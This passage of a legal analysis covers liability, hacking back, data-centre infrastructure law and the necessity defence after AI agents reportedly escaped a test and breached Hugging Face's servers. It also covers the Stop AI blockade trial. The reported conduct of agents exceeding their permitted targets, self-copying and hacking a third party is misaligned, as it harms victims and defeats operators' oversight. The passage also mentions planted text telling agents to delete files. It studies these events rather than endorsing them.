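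*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to change the American rule by making both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Under the terms described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The "should have known" standard would remove much of the difficulty over OpenAI's intent. But the terms 葉 describes would punish companies only after an attack and would give victims no new power to stop an agent during one.

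### Three ways to respond

Blocking the agents on one's own network is lawful. According to Raghavan and colleagues, defenders may generally act inside their own network but take on legal risk when they reach beyond it. Defenders may record what an intruder does or lure it into a decoy system. Using a hidden tracker that keeps reporting after the intruder has copied it elsewhere could violate the Act.

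A company could also defend itself against AI agents by leaving text on its own server that tells any agent reading it to stop, though this would be useless against most human attackers. Leaving such text is probably lawful, because the company does not enter anyone else's computer and the agent fetches the text itself. Text designed to make the agent delete its operator's files is much riskier legally, since a prosecutor could call it a command sent to cause damage.

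Asking a hosting company to cut the agents off is lawful too. The agents had attacked Hugging Face from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left unsecured. Modal controls its own machines and could normally suspend a customer under its contract. A host may refuse such a request, but a court order can compel it to act. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an emergency order that disabled the internet addresses of servers controlling Trickbot, a criminal network. Cutting agents off from one service may not stop them, though. OpenAI's agents used four accounts on four services, according to Forlini.

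Cutting off the Modal application would also have left the models running at OpenAI. To stop them there without OpenAI's help, Hugging Face would have had to enter OpenAI's computers. That would have been intentional access without authorisation, and shutting down the agents would have been intentional damage, which carries up to ten years in prison if losses reach $5,000. Necessity would have been a weak defence, because Hugging Face had already protected itself by lawful means. The Act therefore applies more clearly to a victim who breaks in to stop an agent than to the company whose agent broke in first, because the victim acts on purpose.

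Entering the Modal customer's application would raise the same problem. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it during what the company called its "counter-intervention". Retrieving logs this way is ordinary cooperation if the customer or another authorised person permits it, but a victim who did so without permission could be liable, even if the logs proved useful.

### The defence that Congress rejected

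The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in the House in 2017 and again in 2019, would have legalised some hacking back. A victim could have entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt a continuing attack or monitor the attacker's behaviour. The victim would have had to notify the FBI first and avoid destroying other people's data. The bill would have offered a defence to criminal charges but not to civil claims.

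*Delegating Hacking Back* (Stener, 2026) attributes the bill's failure to concerns about attribution, foreign policy and immunity. The bill would have done little to help Hugging Face anyway, because the trail led first to an innocent customer's application, and the bill excluded intrusions into such intermediaries' computers. By the time anyone identified OpenAI, there was no continuing attack to disrupt.

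Stener instead proposes that federal agencies delegate hacking back to licensed contractors. She argues that section 1030(f) already permits this because the contractors would be carrying out a law enforcement activity.

### The August 2026 memorandum

President Trump adopted a similar idea on 12 August 2026. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on, disrupt or destroy the computer systems of foreign criminal groups. The companies act on the government's behalf and under its supervision.

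One director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must review every operation and approve it in writing. Officials can require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that finds it has unintentionally targeted an American person or a computer in the United States must stop and report the mistake. The directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures.

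Participating companies still face legal risk. The law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* says it is unclear how far section 1030(f) protects a private company acting for the government, so a company that is sued might have to litigate the point. An American contract also gives no immunity from the hacking laws of the country where the target is. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* found that the memorandum lacked details on which its success would depend.

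The programme would not have covered the Hugging Face case even if it had existed in July, because it is limited to foreign groups that commit cybercrime and OpenAI is an American company. Hugging Face could not have acted on its own authority either. Unless it had joined the programme, it could only have passed information to a participating company, which would have had to propose an operation and wait for written approval. The agents took control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers less than 13 hours after gaining their first foothold.

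Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. The programme might then apply, but officials would first have to decide whether an AI developer whose agents escaped during a test is a group that "conducts cyber-enabled crime", which would raise the same doubts about intent as in OpenAI's case. They would also have needed to know whether the agents were foreign, which nobody could have told them for a week.

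### The case against hacking back

The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that a victim who strikes back may hit the wrong party. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whether the intruder was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. The computer it could see attacking it belonged to neither OpenAI nor a criminal. If Hugging Face had struck back at once, it would have hit a customer of Modal and might have destroyed the logs that later helped to explain the attack.

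Bystanders are at risk even when the defender identifies the right machine. Raghavan and colleagues point out that several customers of a cloud company may share the same hardware, so an operation against one customer can disrupt the others.

Retaliation can also escalate. When the FBI and its partners disrupted the Chinese hacking operation Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded them with traffic and gave up only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. A private company could not count on its attackers giving up. The computer scientist James Mickens, quoted by the Harvard Gazette (2026), imagined automated defences that trace an intrusion to another city and strike back by themselves. He compared the result to high-frequency trading, with algorithms reacting to one another. OpenAI's agents had already misjudged which targets they were allowed to attack, and a defensive agent could make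 the same mistake.

Supporters of hacking back reply that the police are too few and too slow, and Stener makes a fair case that law enforcement is overburdened. Their argument is strongest when a victim cannot protect itself by disconnecting, as when a hospital needs its network to treat patients. It is weak in the Hugging Face case, where blocking the agents worked and the remaining difficulty was finding out whom to call. Hugging Face had nothing like the number on a stalled robotaxi to help it trace the agents to OpenAI, whose staff could have begun shutting them down days earlier.

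## Data centres protected as critical infrastructure

Hacking law protects the computers that run an AI system, and a growing body of infrastructure law protects the buildings that house them. Giving some machines more protection than other property is an old idea. In March 1812, when English textile workers known as Luddites were smashing knitting machines, the UK Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* made it a capital crime to break one "without having the Consent or Authority of the Owner", or to force a way into a building with intent to do so.

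The act also applied to people who had broken nothing. Many knitters worked at home on frames that belonged to someone else. A knitter who learned of damage to such a frame had 24 hours to tell the owner or the owner's agent, if either lived within twelve miles. The knitter also had to go before a magistrate within 48 hours for questioning under oath. Failing to do so was a misdemeanour.

Parliament had passed a milder law against frame-breaking in 1788 that let courts transport offenders to a penal colony. One critic of the new bill, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 20 February 1812*, warned that it might "take away mens' lives without at all restraining their offences". He also doubted that witnesses who had kept quiet under the old penalty would speak up under the new one. In a formal protest, recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 02 March 1812*, several peers objected that the bill copied its list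 of crimes from an act written without the death penalty in mind. Parliament replaced the law in December 1813 and brought back transportation.

Modern legislatures have also raised the penalties for tampering with critical infrastructure, meaning facilities whose failure would seriously harm the public. They wrote these laws mainly to protect power stations and pipelines, but some of the laws now cover data centres, the large buildings full of computers where most AI systems run.

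### Federal law and the power supply

The main federal offence for damaging the equipment that powers a data centre is *Destruction of an energy facility*, section 1366 of title 18 of the US Code. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" damages a facility that produces, stores, transmits or distributes electricity or fuel. The maximum sentence is five years in prison if the damage exceeds $5,000, and 20 years if it exceeds $100,000. The 20-year maximum also applies to damage of any amount that significantly interrupts the facility's operation. If somebody dies, the maximum is life in prison.

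Congress raised the main penalty from ten years to 20 in 2001 and added conspiracy in 2006. An organiser who agrees to the 20-year offence but never visits the site therefore faces the same maximum as the person who does the damage.

The substation that supplies a data centre is an energy facility, but the data centre itself does not become one merely by using electricity. A data centre with its own gas turbines or large batteries may qualify, even before they are working, because the section covers facilities under construction.

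The section requires damage, however. On an ordinary reading, a person who interrupts the supply by opening a switch, without breaking anything, has not caused damage. The next section of the code, on satellites, is broader. It punishes anyone who intentionally interferes with a communications or weather satellite without the operator's authority, even if the satellite is unharmed. The same chapter of the US Code, *Malicious Mischief*, also includes section 1362, on communication lines, stations and systems.

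Prosecutors rarely use section 1366. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal enforcement records, counted three prosecutions and five convictions in the 2026 fiscal year up to May.

### State laws written for pipelines

States began to raise penalties for protest on or near energy infrastructure after 2016, when thousands of people gathered at Standing Rock to oppose the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Type Investigations' *The War on Protest* (2024) counted 19 recent state laws of this kind as of April 2024. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *US Protest Law Tracker* covers a wider group of measures that restrict protest. By autumn 2026, it listed 61 enacted since 2017, six more than a year earlier.

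Under Florida's 2024 law, a person who enters an infrastructure site despite notice that entry is forbidden commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, even if they touch nothing. The law covers electricity, gas, water, mining and telecommunications facilities. Arkansas allows up to six years for purposely entering or staying on oil and gas infrastructure, and up to 20 for purposely causing any damage to it. The Arkansas law does not define damage, and ICNL warns that protesters who paint slogans on construction materials could face the longer sentence. Other states have lower maximums for infrastructure trespass, including 30 months in Indiana and six months in Montana, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site.

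Alabama sets an unusually low threshold of guilt for interrupting a facility's operations. Unauthorized entry must be intentional and carries up to a year in jail. But the statute, as Counsel Stack publishes it, makes it a felony to interrupt operations "intentionally, recklessly, or with criminal negligence". ICNL puts the sentence for a trespasser who does this at one to ten years. Someone who climbs a substation fence and disables the equipment through criminal negligence could face the same charge as someone who went there to wreck it.

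Several states also punish organisers. Oklahoma can fine an organisation $1 million for conspiring in a trespass, according to the ACLU's *Where Anti-Protest Bills Have Been Introduced*. Lawfare reports that Montana can fine a conspiring organisation ten times the trespasser's fine. Alabama has extended its definition of a "person" to include non-profits. The West Virginia Legislature's *HB 3504* (2025) is narrower, because it punishes conspiracy to trespass only if somebody then trespasses.

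### Britain's sabotage offence

Britain's sabotage offence, in section 12 of the *National Security Act 2023*, covers damage to any asset, critical or not, and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The offender must cause the damage intentionally or recklessly, for a purpose that they know, or should realise from what they know, is harmful to the country's safety or interests. They must also meet a "foreign power condition", which broadly means acting for a foreign state or intending to benefit one.

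The Act defines damage to include a temporary loss of availability or function. An English court held that a wheel clamp had not damaged the car it immobilised, but under the Act both clamping a car and switching off a server for ten minutes would count as damage. The UK government argued that the Criminal Damage Act and the Computer Misuse Act were not sufficient for sabotage linked to a foreign state. Section 18 also covers organisers, because it applies to people who prepare for acts they intend someone else to commit.

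Section 12 does not cover ordinary protesters because of its foreign power condition, but they can still commit an offence under section 5, which restricts access to "prohibited places" such as defence sites. The Scottish Activist Legal Project's *National Security Act 2023 Guide* (2026) describes two activists who blocked the entrance to the Leonardo arms factory in Edinburgh in 2025 by locking themselves to a van. Police arrested them for breach of the peace and then charged them under section 5. Each received a £250 fiscal fine, which Scottish prosecutors can offer instead of a trial. An ordinary commercial data centre is probably not a prohibited place, but ministers can add sites to the list.

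### Which definitions include data centres

British ministers designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation made it easier for the industry to get government help in a crisis, but it created no new crime. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would add legal duties. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, it would cover data centres with a rated computing load above one megawatt if they rent space to several customers, and those of ten megawatts or more if they serve only their owner. Operators would have to report serious incidents to Ofcom, the communications regulator, within 24 hours and give fuller details within 72. These duties would fall on operators, whereas the American state laws mostly penalise outsiders.

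The clearest American text is the draft *Critical Infrastructure Security Act* from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of state legislators and businesses that circulates model bills for states to copy. The draft explicitly lists data centres, alongside internet exchange points and emergency communications systems. ALEC's members must still debate and vote on it.

Maryland uses a general definition instead. A 2026 computer crime law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 482*, covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that their incapacity would have a debilitating impact. In April 2026, Virginia extended an existing offence to include intentional damage to an IT system used to provide public services, utilities or other critical infrastructure, according to LegiList's *Damage or trespass to public services or utilities or critical infrastructure*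 (2026). The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 429* (2026) covers computers used to operate, monitor, secure or control critical infrastructure, though it does not name data centres.

Under definitions like Maryland's, whether a data centre counts as critical infrastructure may depend on what it does. A data centre that holds hospital records or routes emergency calls qualifies easily. It is harder to argue that one used only to train a company's next AI model qualifies, because losing it might set the company back months without debilitating anybody else. The prosecutor's case is much easier to make if the same building also runs models that hospitals or utilities use every day.

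Experts told a House subcommittee that the federal government needed to do more to recognise how much harm an attack on a data centre could cause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*.

### What prosecutors have charged

Ordinary criminal law has been enough to prosecute the best-known cases. In 2021, the FBI arrested a Texan, Seth Pendley, who allegedly planned to blow up a data centre in Virginia. According to HSToday's *Texas Militia Forum Member Charged*, he had tried to get an explosive device from an undercover FBI employee. Prosecutors charged him with a malicious attempt to destroy a building with an explosive, an offence that does not depend on what the building contains. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

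In June 2026 an explosion damaged an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data centre. *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) reports that a grand jury indicted Xander McLendon, 23, for arson, burglary, criminal damage and two weapons offences. His trial is due in March 2027. Rossmann gives no motive, so it would be premature to call this an attack on AI. The damage came to nearly $148,000, above the threshold for a 20-year sentence under section 1366, but McLendon was charged only with ordinary offences.

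Many people who attack infrastructure have no interest in computers. OPB's *Washington man pleads guilty to string of power station attacks* (2026) describes a man whose attacks, according to investigators, were part of a plan to commit burglaries during blackouts.

Hostility to data centres is nevertheless growing. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that a group accused of plotting to attack a martial arts event at the White House in June had listed data centres among its grievances. Dutch police arrested hundreds of people after a protest at a Microsoft data centre turned violent (Tom's Hardware, *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*). American protests have mostly been calmer. Morales (2026) found that most of those arrested by early August had acted peacefully and broken only "petty rules" (*At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*).

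### The same act under two sets of laws

The table compares maximum prison sentences for the same conduct under ordinary law and infrastructure law. The comparison covers cases where the site meets the relevant definition and nobody's life is in danger.

| Act | Ordinary law | Infrastructure or sabotage law |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a Florida site despite a warning sign | 60 days | 5 years |
| Trespassing at an Alabama substation, doing $200 of deliberate damage and interrupting supply | 6 months for the damage | 10 years under state law, 20 under federal law |
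| Disabling an English data centre on behalf of a foreign state | 10 years | Life |

The Florida trespasser's maximum sentence is about 30 times longer, although the conduct is the same and the site is unharmed. The increase in Alabama is easier to defend because ordinary criminal damage law sets the penalty largely by the cost of repair, and a $200 repair bill is a poor measure of the harm a blackout causes.

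### Hospitals, protesters and the right penalty

Supporters of these laws mainly argue, as ALEC's draft does, that ordinary trespass, damage and computer-crime laws "may not fully account for the heightened public danger" when someone targets critical infrastructure. Data centres illustrate this danger because unrelated customers often share them. Someone who cuts the power to stop an AI model may also cut off a hospital's records or an ambulance dispatcher, and usually cannot find out beforehand who else depends on the site.

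This is a convincing reason to punish interruptions severely, but a much weaker one for punishing entry. A protester who walks through an open gate with a banner has not interrupted anyone's treatment. An ordinary trespass offence already gives police grounds to arrest an intruder early, even if nobody can tell a protester from a saboteur until it is too late. The draft, which is more careful here than Florida's law, makes simple entry a misdemeanour and raises it to a felony if, for example, the intruder intends damage, carries a weapon or substantially interrupts an essential service.

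Civil-liberties groups object that legislators have used the language of safety against political opponents. Elly Page of ICNL told a congressional subcommittee that fossil fuel interests had promoted the laws. Page (2022) argued in *Protecting Americans' Right to Peaceful Assembly* that the laws create vague offences that can cover nonviolent protest and carry extreme penalties. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, reports that a week after Louisiana enacted its infrastructure law, opponents of the Bayou Bridge pipeline faced trespass charges for boating on public waters at the edge of the pipeline's route.

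Clauses that protect lawful protest do not fully resolve the objection. Alabama's statute preserves "lawful assembly", which helps people on the pavement outside, but they were not trespassing anyway. Someone who steps over the boundary loses that protection and may face far more than the usual penalty for trespass. Large fines for organisations may also lead a cautious non-profit to refuse to support even a lawful demonstration if it cannot be sure that everyone will stay outside the fence.

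Louisiana's House Bill 429 makes unauthorised entry to critical infrastructure terrorism, punishable by five to 20 years at hard labour, if the person intends to influence government policy "by intimidation or coercion". If protesters occupied a data centre to demand a pause in AI development, a prosecutor might call it coercion, while the protesters would call it civil disobedience. ALEC's draft has a similar terrorism provision but adds that protest or civil disobedience does not by itself establish terrorist intent. Any state that adopts Louisiana's approach should also include this qualification.

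### An emergency shutdown or sabotage?

Many server rooms have a red button on the wall for cutting the power in an emergency, such as a fire. Whether pressing it is a crime often depends on permission, as it did for the frame-breakers of 1812. A technician who smells smoke and presses the button has the operator's implied consent, and a firefighter has legal authority. A contractor who presses it because he believes that an AI model is about to escape is in a much weaker legal position. He could argue that by installing an emergency button the operator consented to its use in any emergency, but the operator would reply that it installed the button for fires and electric shocks.

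ALEC's draft would give the contractor a better argument than most such laws would. Its definition of sabotage includes disabling infrastructure, without authority, with intent to disrupt its operation. The contractor plainly has that intent, since an emergency shutdown is meant to disrupt operation. But the draft defines "without authority" as lacking "permission, privilege, license, legal right, or other authorization", and lawyers have long described necessity as a privilege. If it counts here, someone who acts out of genuine necessity has authority and so commits no sabotage. The draft's findings also state that emergency response should not be criminal merely because it takes place near critical infrastructure. That finding was probably meant to protect ambulance crews, but a defence lawyer could cite it.

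Other laws distinguish the contractor from a saboteur less directly. Section 1366 does not apply if he shuts the computers down without damaging anything. Louisiana's new offence of electronic interference applies only if he acts maliciously, so he could argue that he was trying to protect people. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3093* would make the owner's consent a defence to damaging infrastructure, which would help the technician more than the contractor.

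Britain's sabotage offence distinguishes most clearly between hostile and protective shutdowns, because it depends on the person's purpose. Someone who shuts down a data centre to protect the public does not normally have a purpose prejudicial to the country's safety, and is unlikely to be acting for a foreign power. The Computer Misuse Act could still apply, because it does not require a hostile purpose.

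Section 1366, Louisiana's bill, Britain's section 12 and ALEC's draft contain no express exception for someone who shuts down computers because of what the computers are doing. A contractor who did this would probably have to argue necessity, as the protesters who blockaded OpenAI's offices did. He would be much safer with an order from an authorised official, which is part of the appeal of proposals to let ministers shut down data centres.

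## The OpenAI blockade trial and the necessity defence

In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, of four misdemeanours for her part in blockading OpenAI's headquarters. She had hoped to rely on necessity, the defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. Her case was a poor test of that defence because the catastrophe she feared was, by her own estimate, up to three years away, and the office she was blocking was closed for the weekend.

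### A chained door on a Saturday

Kaufmyn belongs to Stop AI, a small Bay Area group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development. According to Techdirt, climate groups such as Just Stop Oil inspired it. On 22 February 2025 another member, Guido Reichstadter, locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front door. KQED reports that he claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to the protesters' lives. Kaufmyn and others then sat down in front of the door.

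OpenAI called 911. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. None of these offences requires any damage, and nobody accused her of touching a computer. Reichstadter and a co-founder of the group faced charges too, but Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. All three admitted blocking the business, so her best hope of acquittal was to argue that she was justified in doing so.

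Her lawyers wanted evidence from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had once described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us". In November 2025 a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The court quashed the subpoena in December. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Kaufmyn still hoped to call him if the judge allowed the necessity defence.

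Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI, testified for the defence. Kaufmyn said afterwards that, given his testimony, the guilty verdicts on all four counts surprised her. Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the business interference count "because of first amendment issues", according to her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge may have had in mind that the section behind that count exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity.

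Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail. The judge sentenced her to 14 days, of which she had to serve seven under California's credit rules. He or she also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She began her sentence on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, Khan (2026) condemned the imprisonment on behalf of a human rights group. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end".

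### Did the jury consider necessity?

It is unclear whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity. When the trial opened, Mishaan intended to argue the defence but did not yet have permission. *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reports that jurors were not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that they at least heard the argument. Russell's appearance also suggests this, because his opinion of AI has little bearing on whether anyone sat in front of a door.

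Neither is proof, because San Francisco juries sometimes hear a lot about a protester's reasons without any reported ruling on necessity. This happened in the trial of seven people who blocked the Golden Gate Bridge for four hours in April 2024, where much of the defence evidence concerned the war in Gaza.

If the judge instructed the jury on necessity, the twelve jurors considered the defence and rejected it. Without that instruction, they had no legal basis for acquitting her on that ground, even if Russell alarmed them. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the verdict as a jury's opinion on the danger of AI. The verdict also sets no precedent either way.

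An appeal could have clarified the matter, but accounts of the sentence mention only Mishaan's plan to challenge the stay-away order. California allows 30 days after judgment to appeal in a misdemeanour case, so the ordinary deadline has passed.

### California's elements, one by one

Judges, not legislators, created California's general necessity defence. The state's standard jury instruction, CALCRIM 3403, requires the defendant to prove six things on the balance of probabilities:

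- She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
- She had no adequate legal alternative.
- Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
- She actually believed that the acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
- A reasonable person would have believed so too.
- She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A judge may keep the defence from the jury if any of these elements lacks substantial evidence, which is how most protesters lose the defence.

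The defence requires **imminence** because it applies only in an "emergency". California courts have said that the threatened harm must be in the immediate future, near enough to force a decision but with a little time to consider the options. Kaufmyn told a press conference in November 2025 that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Even one year is far outside what courts normally call an emergency. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, an interview from jail, she also listed harms that she said AI was already causing, including surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. Those harms are more immediate, but locking a door in San Francisco would do even less to prevent them than to prevent extinction.

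Her position on legal alternatives was weaker still. The police offered her one a few feet away. She could also lobby, campaign or sue. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other companies in November 2026 to freeze frontier AI development. Kaufmyn would answer that an alternative that does not work is not adequate. For example, Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices and never heard from its chief executive. But courts generally distinguish between having no lawful option and having one that failed to persuade anyone. Kaufmyn's later explanation of her protests also supports the prosecution on this point. After her conviction, she began demonstrating at City Hall because, she said, the legislators there were "the ones that need to stop those companies".

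*In re Eichorn* (1998) is an example of a defendant with no real alternative. Police cited James Eichorn, a homeless man, for sleeping in a civic centre in Santa Ana, and a California appeal court held that he should have had the chance to argue necessity. He needed to sleep somewhere, he had evidence that the shelters were full that night, and lobbying would not have got him a bed in time.

**Proportionality** is the easiest element for Kaufmyn to establish. Chaining a door is dangerous if people inside need to escape a fire, but the offices were closed that day, so the risk was presumably small, and it is trivial compared with human extinction.

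Nobody seems to doubt that Kaufmyn believed in the danger, and there is a respectable case that a reasonable person could too. KQED notes that Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 20%. Altman himself signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI nevertheless dismissed Russell's views as "speculative" and "alarmist" when Elon Musk called him as an expert in a separate lawsuit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The judge in that case barred him from discussing extinction, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports, but Musk's claim, unlike Kaufmyn's defence, did not depend on whether AI might kill everyone.

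Jurors must judge reasonableness by the circumstances at the time the defendant acted. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 therefore would not have helped Kaufmyn even if it had happened before her trial, but it might help someone who blocks a door next year.

The harder part of the belief element is that she had to reasonably believe the blockade was necessary to prevent the harm. California's instruction does not list effectiveness separately, but it matters here. The offices were closed, OpenAI's models run in data centres elsewhere, its rivals were unaffected, and the police could end the blockade with bolt cutters. Reichstadter himself described the blockades' achievement as having "gotten attention around the world". Attention may eventually lead to a change in the law, but the law would then prevent the harm, and the protester could have sought attention by protesting on the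 pavement.

Kaufmyn easily meets the last element because she taught at a community college for 40 years and did not build the models. An OpenAI engineer who sabotaged a system he had made dangerous might have difficulty meeting it.

### Pipelines, a power station and a hacksaw blade

The most useful comparison is with the "valve turners", climate activists, because they did stop a machine. In October 2016 they closed emergency valves on oil pipelines in several American states. In Minnesota a judge allowed three of them to argue necessity, and an appeal court let that ruling stand. At the trial in 2018 the judge acquitted them before they could present that defence, because the prosecution had not proved that they damaged anything.

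Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State, and his trial judge barred him from arguing necessity. In *State v. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals overturned his burglary conviction because he had offered enough evidence of necessity for a jury to consider, including his long record of lawful campaigning that had failed. Closing the valve also stopped the oil for a time, so he could argue that the act itself did some good.

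The Washington Supreme Court soon narrowed that opening. In 2021 it refused the necessity defence to George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor who had stood on railway tracks in Spokane to stop trains carrying coal and oil. The court reasoned that people always have reasonable legal alternatives to disobeying a constitutional law. Under that reasoning, a protester cannot establish necessity by showing that petitions failed, however many there were.

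Federal courts in California are stricter again. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had splashed fake blood around a tax office in Arizona over American policy in El Salvador. The Ninth Circuit held that necessity never covers indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law other than the one being protested against. The court reasoned that a lawful alternative always exists because Congress can always change a policy, and that obstructing a tax office does not by itself stop a war. Kaufmyn was not protesting against the law of trespass, so her protest was indirect in the same sense. *Schoon* did not bind Begert, but a California appeal court had reached a similar result on narrower grounds in *People v. Garziano* (1991). It refused the defence to anti-abortion protesters because a lawful abortion was not a harm that others were entitled to prevent. Developing AI is also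 lawful, though it is not a constitutional right as abortion then was.

English law can look more favourable to protesters. In 2007 Greenpeace activists climbed a chimney at Kingsnorth, a coal-fired power station in Kent, to try to shut the station down, and painted the prime minister's first name on the chimney. At their trial for criminal damage, they relied on the statutory "lawful excuse" for people who damage property to protect other property. The climate scientist James Hansen testified for them, much as Russell did for Kaufmyn, and the jury acquitted them in 2008.

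A jury's acquittal does not bind later courts, and the appeal courts have been much less receptive to such arguments. *R v Hill and Hall* (1989) concerned two women who each had a hacksaw blade for cutting the fence of an American naval base in Wales. They feared that the base would attract a Soviet nuclear strike on nearby homes, and hoped that cutting enough fences would persuade the Americans to leave. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions because sawing through a fence was too remote from protecting anyone's house. In March 2024 the same court narrowed a related excuse, for people who believe that the owner would have consented to the damage had they known the circumstances. It ruled that those circumstances do not include the merits or urgency of the protester's cause.

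Neither excuse would have helped Kaufmyn much in England, because both apply to criminal damage and prosecutors would probably have charged her with aggravated trespass.

These cases show why the necessity defence usually fails when the harm is distant or widely spread. The elements of the defence tend to fail together. If a danger is years away, there is time to use lawful means. If thousands of people and companies contribute to it, stopping one of them for an afternoon changes almost nothing, so the protester has to rely on persuading others, and a judge will ask why that required breaking the law. Legislators are also likely to have discussed such a danger already, so an acquittal begins to look like a court overruling them.

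Without a necessity defence, a protester's reasons have much less legal weight. The prosecutor in the Golden Gate Bridge trial told jurors that the defendants' motive might have been to end the killing in Gaza, but that their intent was to stop traffic. According to Mission Local (2026), she cited their earlier research into legal justifications as evidence of that intent. The jury convicted all seven of several misdemeanours. It deadlocked on trespassing to interfere with a business, with eleven jurors for acquittal, and on felony conspiracy, with ten for conviction. The jury in Kaufmyn's case had an easier decision on trespass because she sat at the business's front door and had said she aimed to close it.

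### Unplugging a machine that is hurting someone

Suppose an AI-controlled lifting robot in a Californian care home is pressing a resident against a bed rail. A visitor shouts for help, but nobody comes, so he unplugs the robot. The table compares his case with Kaufmyn's.

| Element | Kaufmyn's blockade | The visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Feared harm up to three years away | Injury under way |
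| No adequate legal alternative | Could protest, lobby or sue | Nothing else quick enough |
| No greater danger created | Probably satisfied | Satisfied, unless the plug also powers a ventilator |
| Actual belief | Sincere about the danger, less clearly about the remedy | Satisfied |
| Reasonable belief | Arguable about the danger, weak about the remedy | Satisfied |
| No contribution to the emergency | Satisfied | Satisfied, unless he had tampered with the robot |

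The visitor has a stronger case than Kaufmyn on timing, alternatives and effectiveness. His case is no stronger on proportionality, where hers was already strong, and the harm he prevents is far smaller than the one she feared. He could also rely on defence of another person, and it is hard to imagine a prosecutor charging him.

His defence would weaken quickly if he went further. Once he has unplugged the robot and the resident is free, smashing it prevents no further harm. He might also drive to the operator's office and cut the power to the server that controls the same robots in ten other homes. Even if he might be right that another resident is in danger, he would have time to telephone the operator or the police, and other residents might be hanging in mid-air when their robots stop.

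Defendants trying to prevent a more distant harm often compare themselves to rescuers. Wayne Hsiung, an animal-rights activist on trial in California for taking birds he said were sick and dying, likened himself to someone who breaks a car window to save a child or pet on a hot day. DairyNews.today's *Animal Rights Activist Convicted on Charges* reports that the jury convicted him. California's statute on animals trapped in hot cars requires that the rescuer have no other way in, contact the authorities first and wait with the animal until they arrive.

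The contractor who presses a data centre's emergency button because he thinks an AI model is about to escape has a case between Kaufmyn's and the visitor's. He is at the right machine, perhaps at the right moment, so his case is far stronger than Kaufmyn's on effectiveness and probably on timing. His difficulty is showing that his belief was reasonable. He has a plausible defence if he has watched the model copy itself to outside servers and cannot reach anyone in charge, but a weak one if he has only read some alarming output on a screen.

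### Should the defence cover catastrophic risk?

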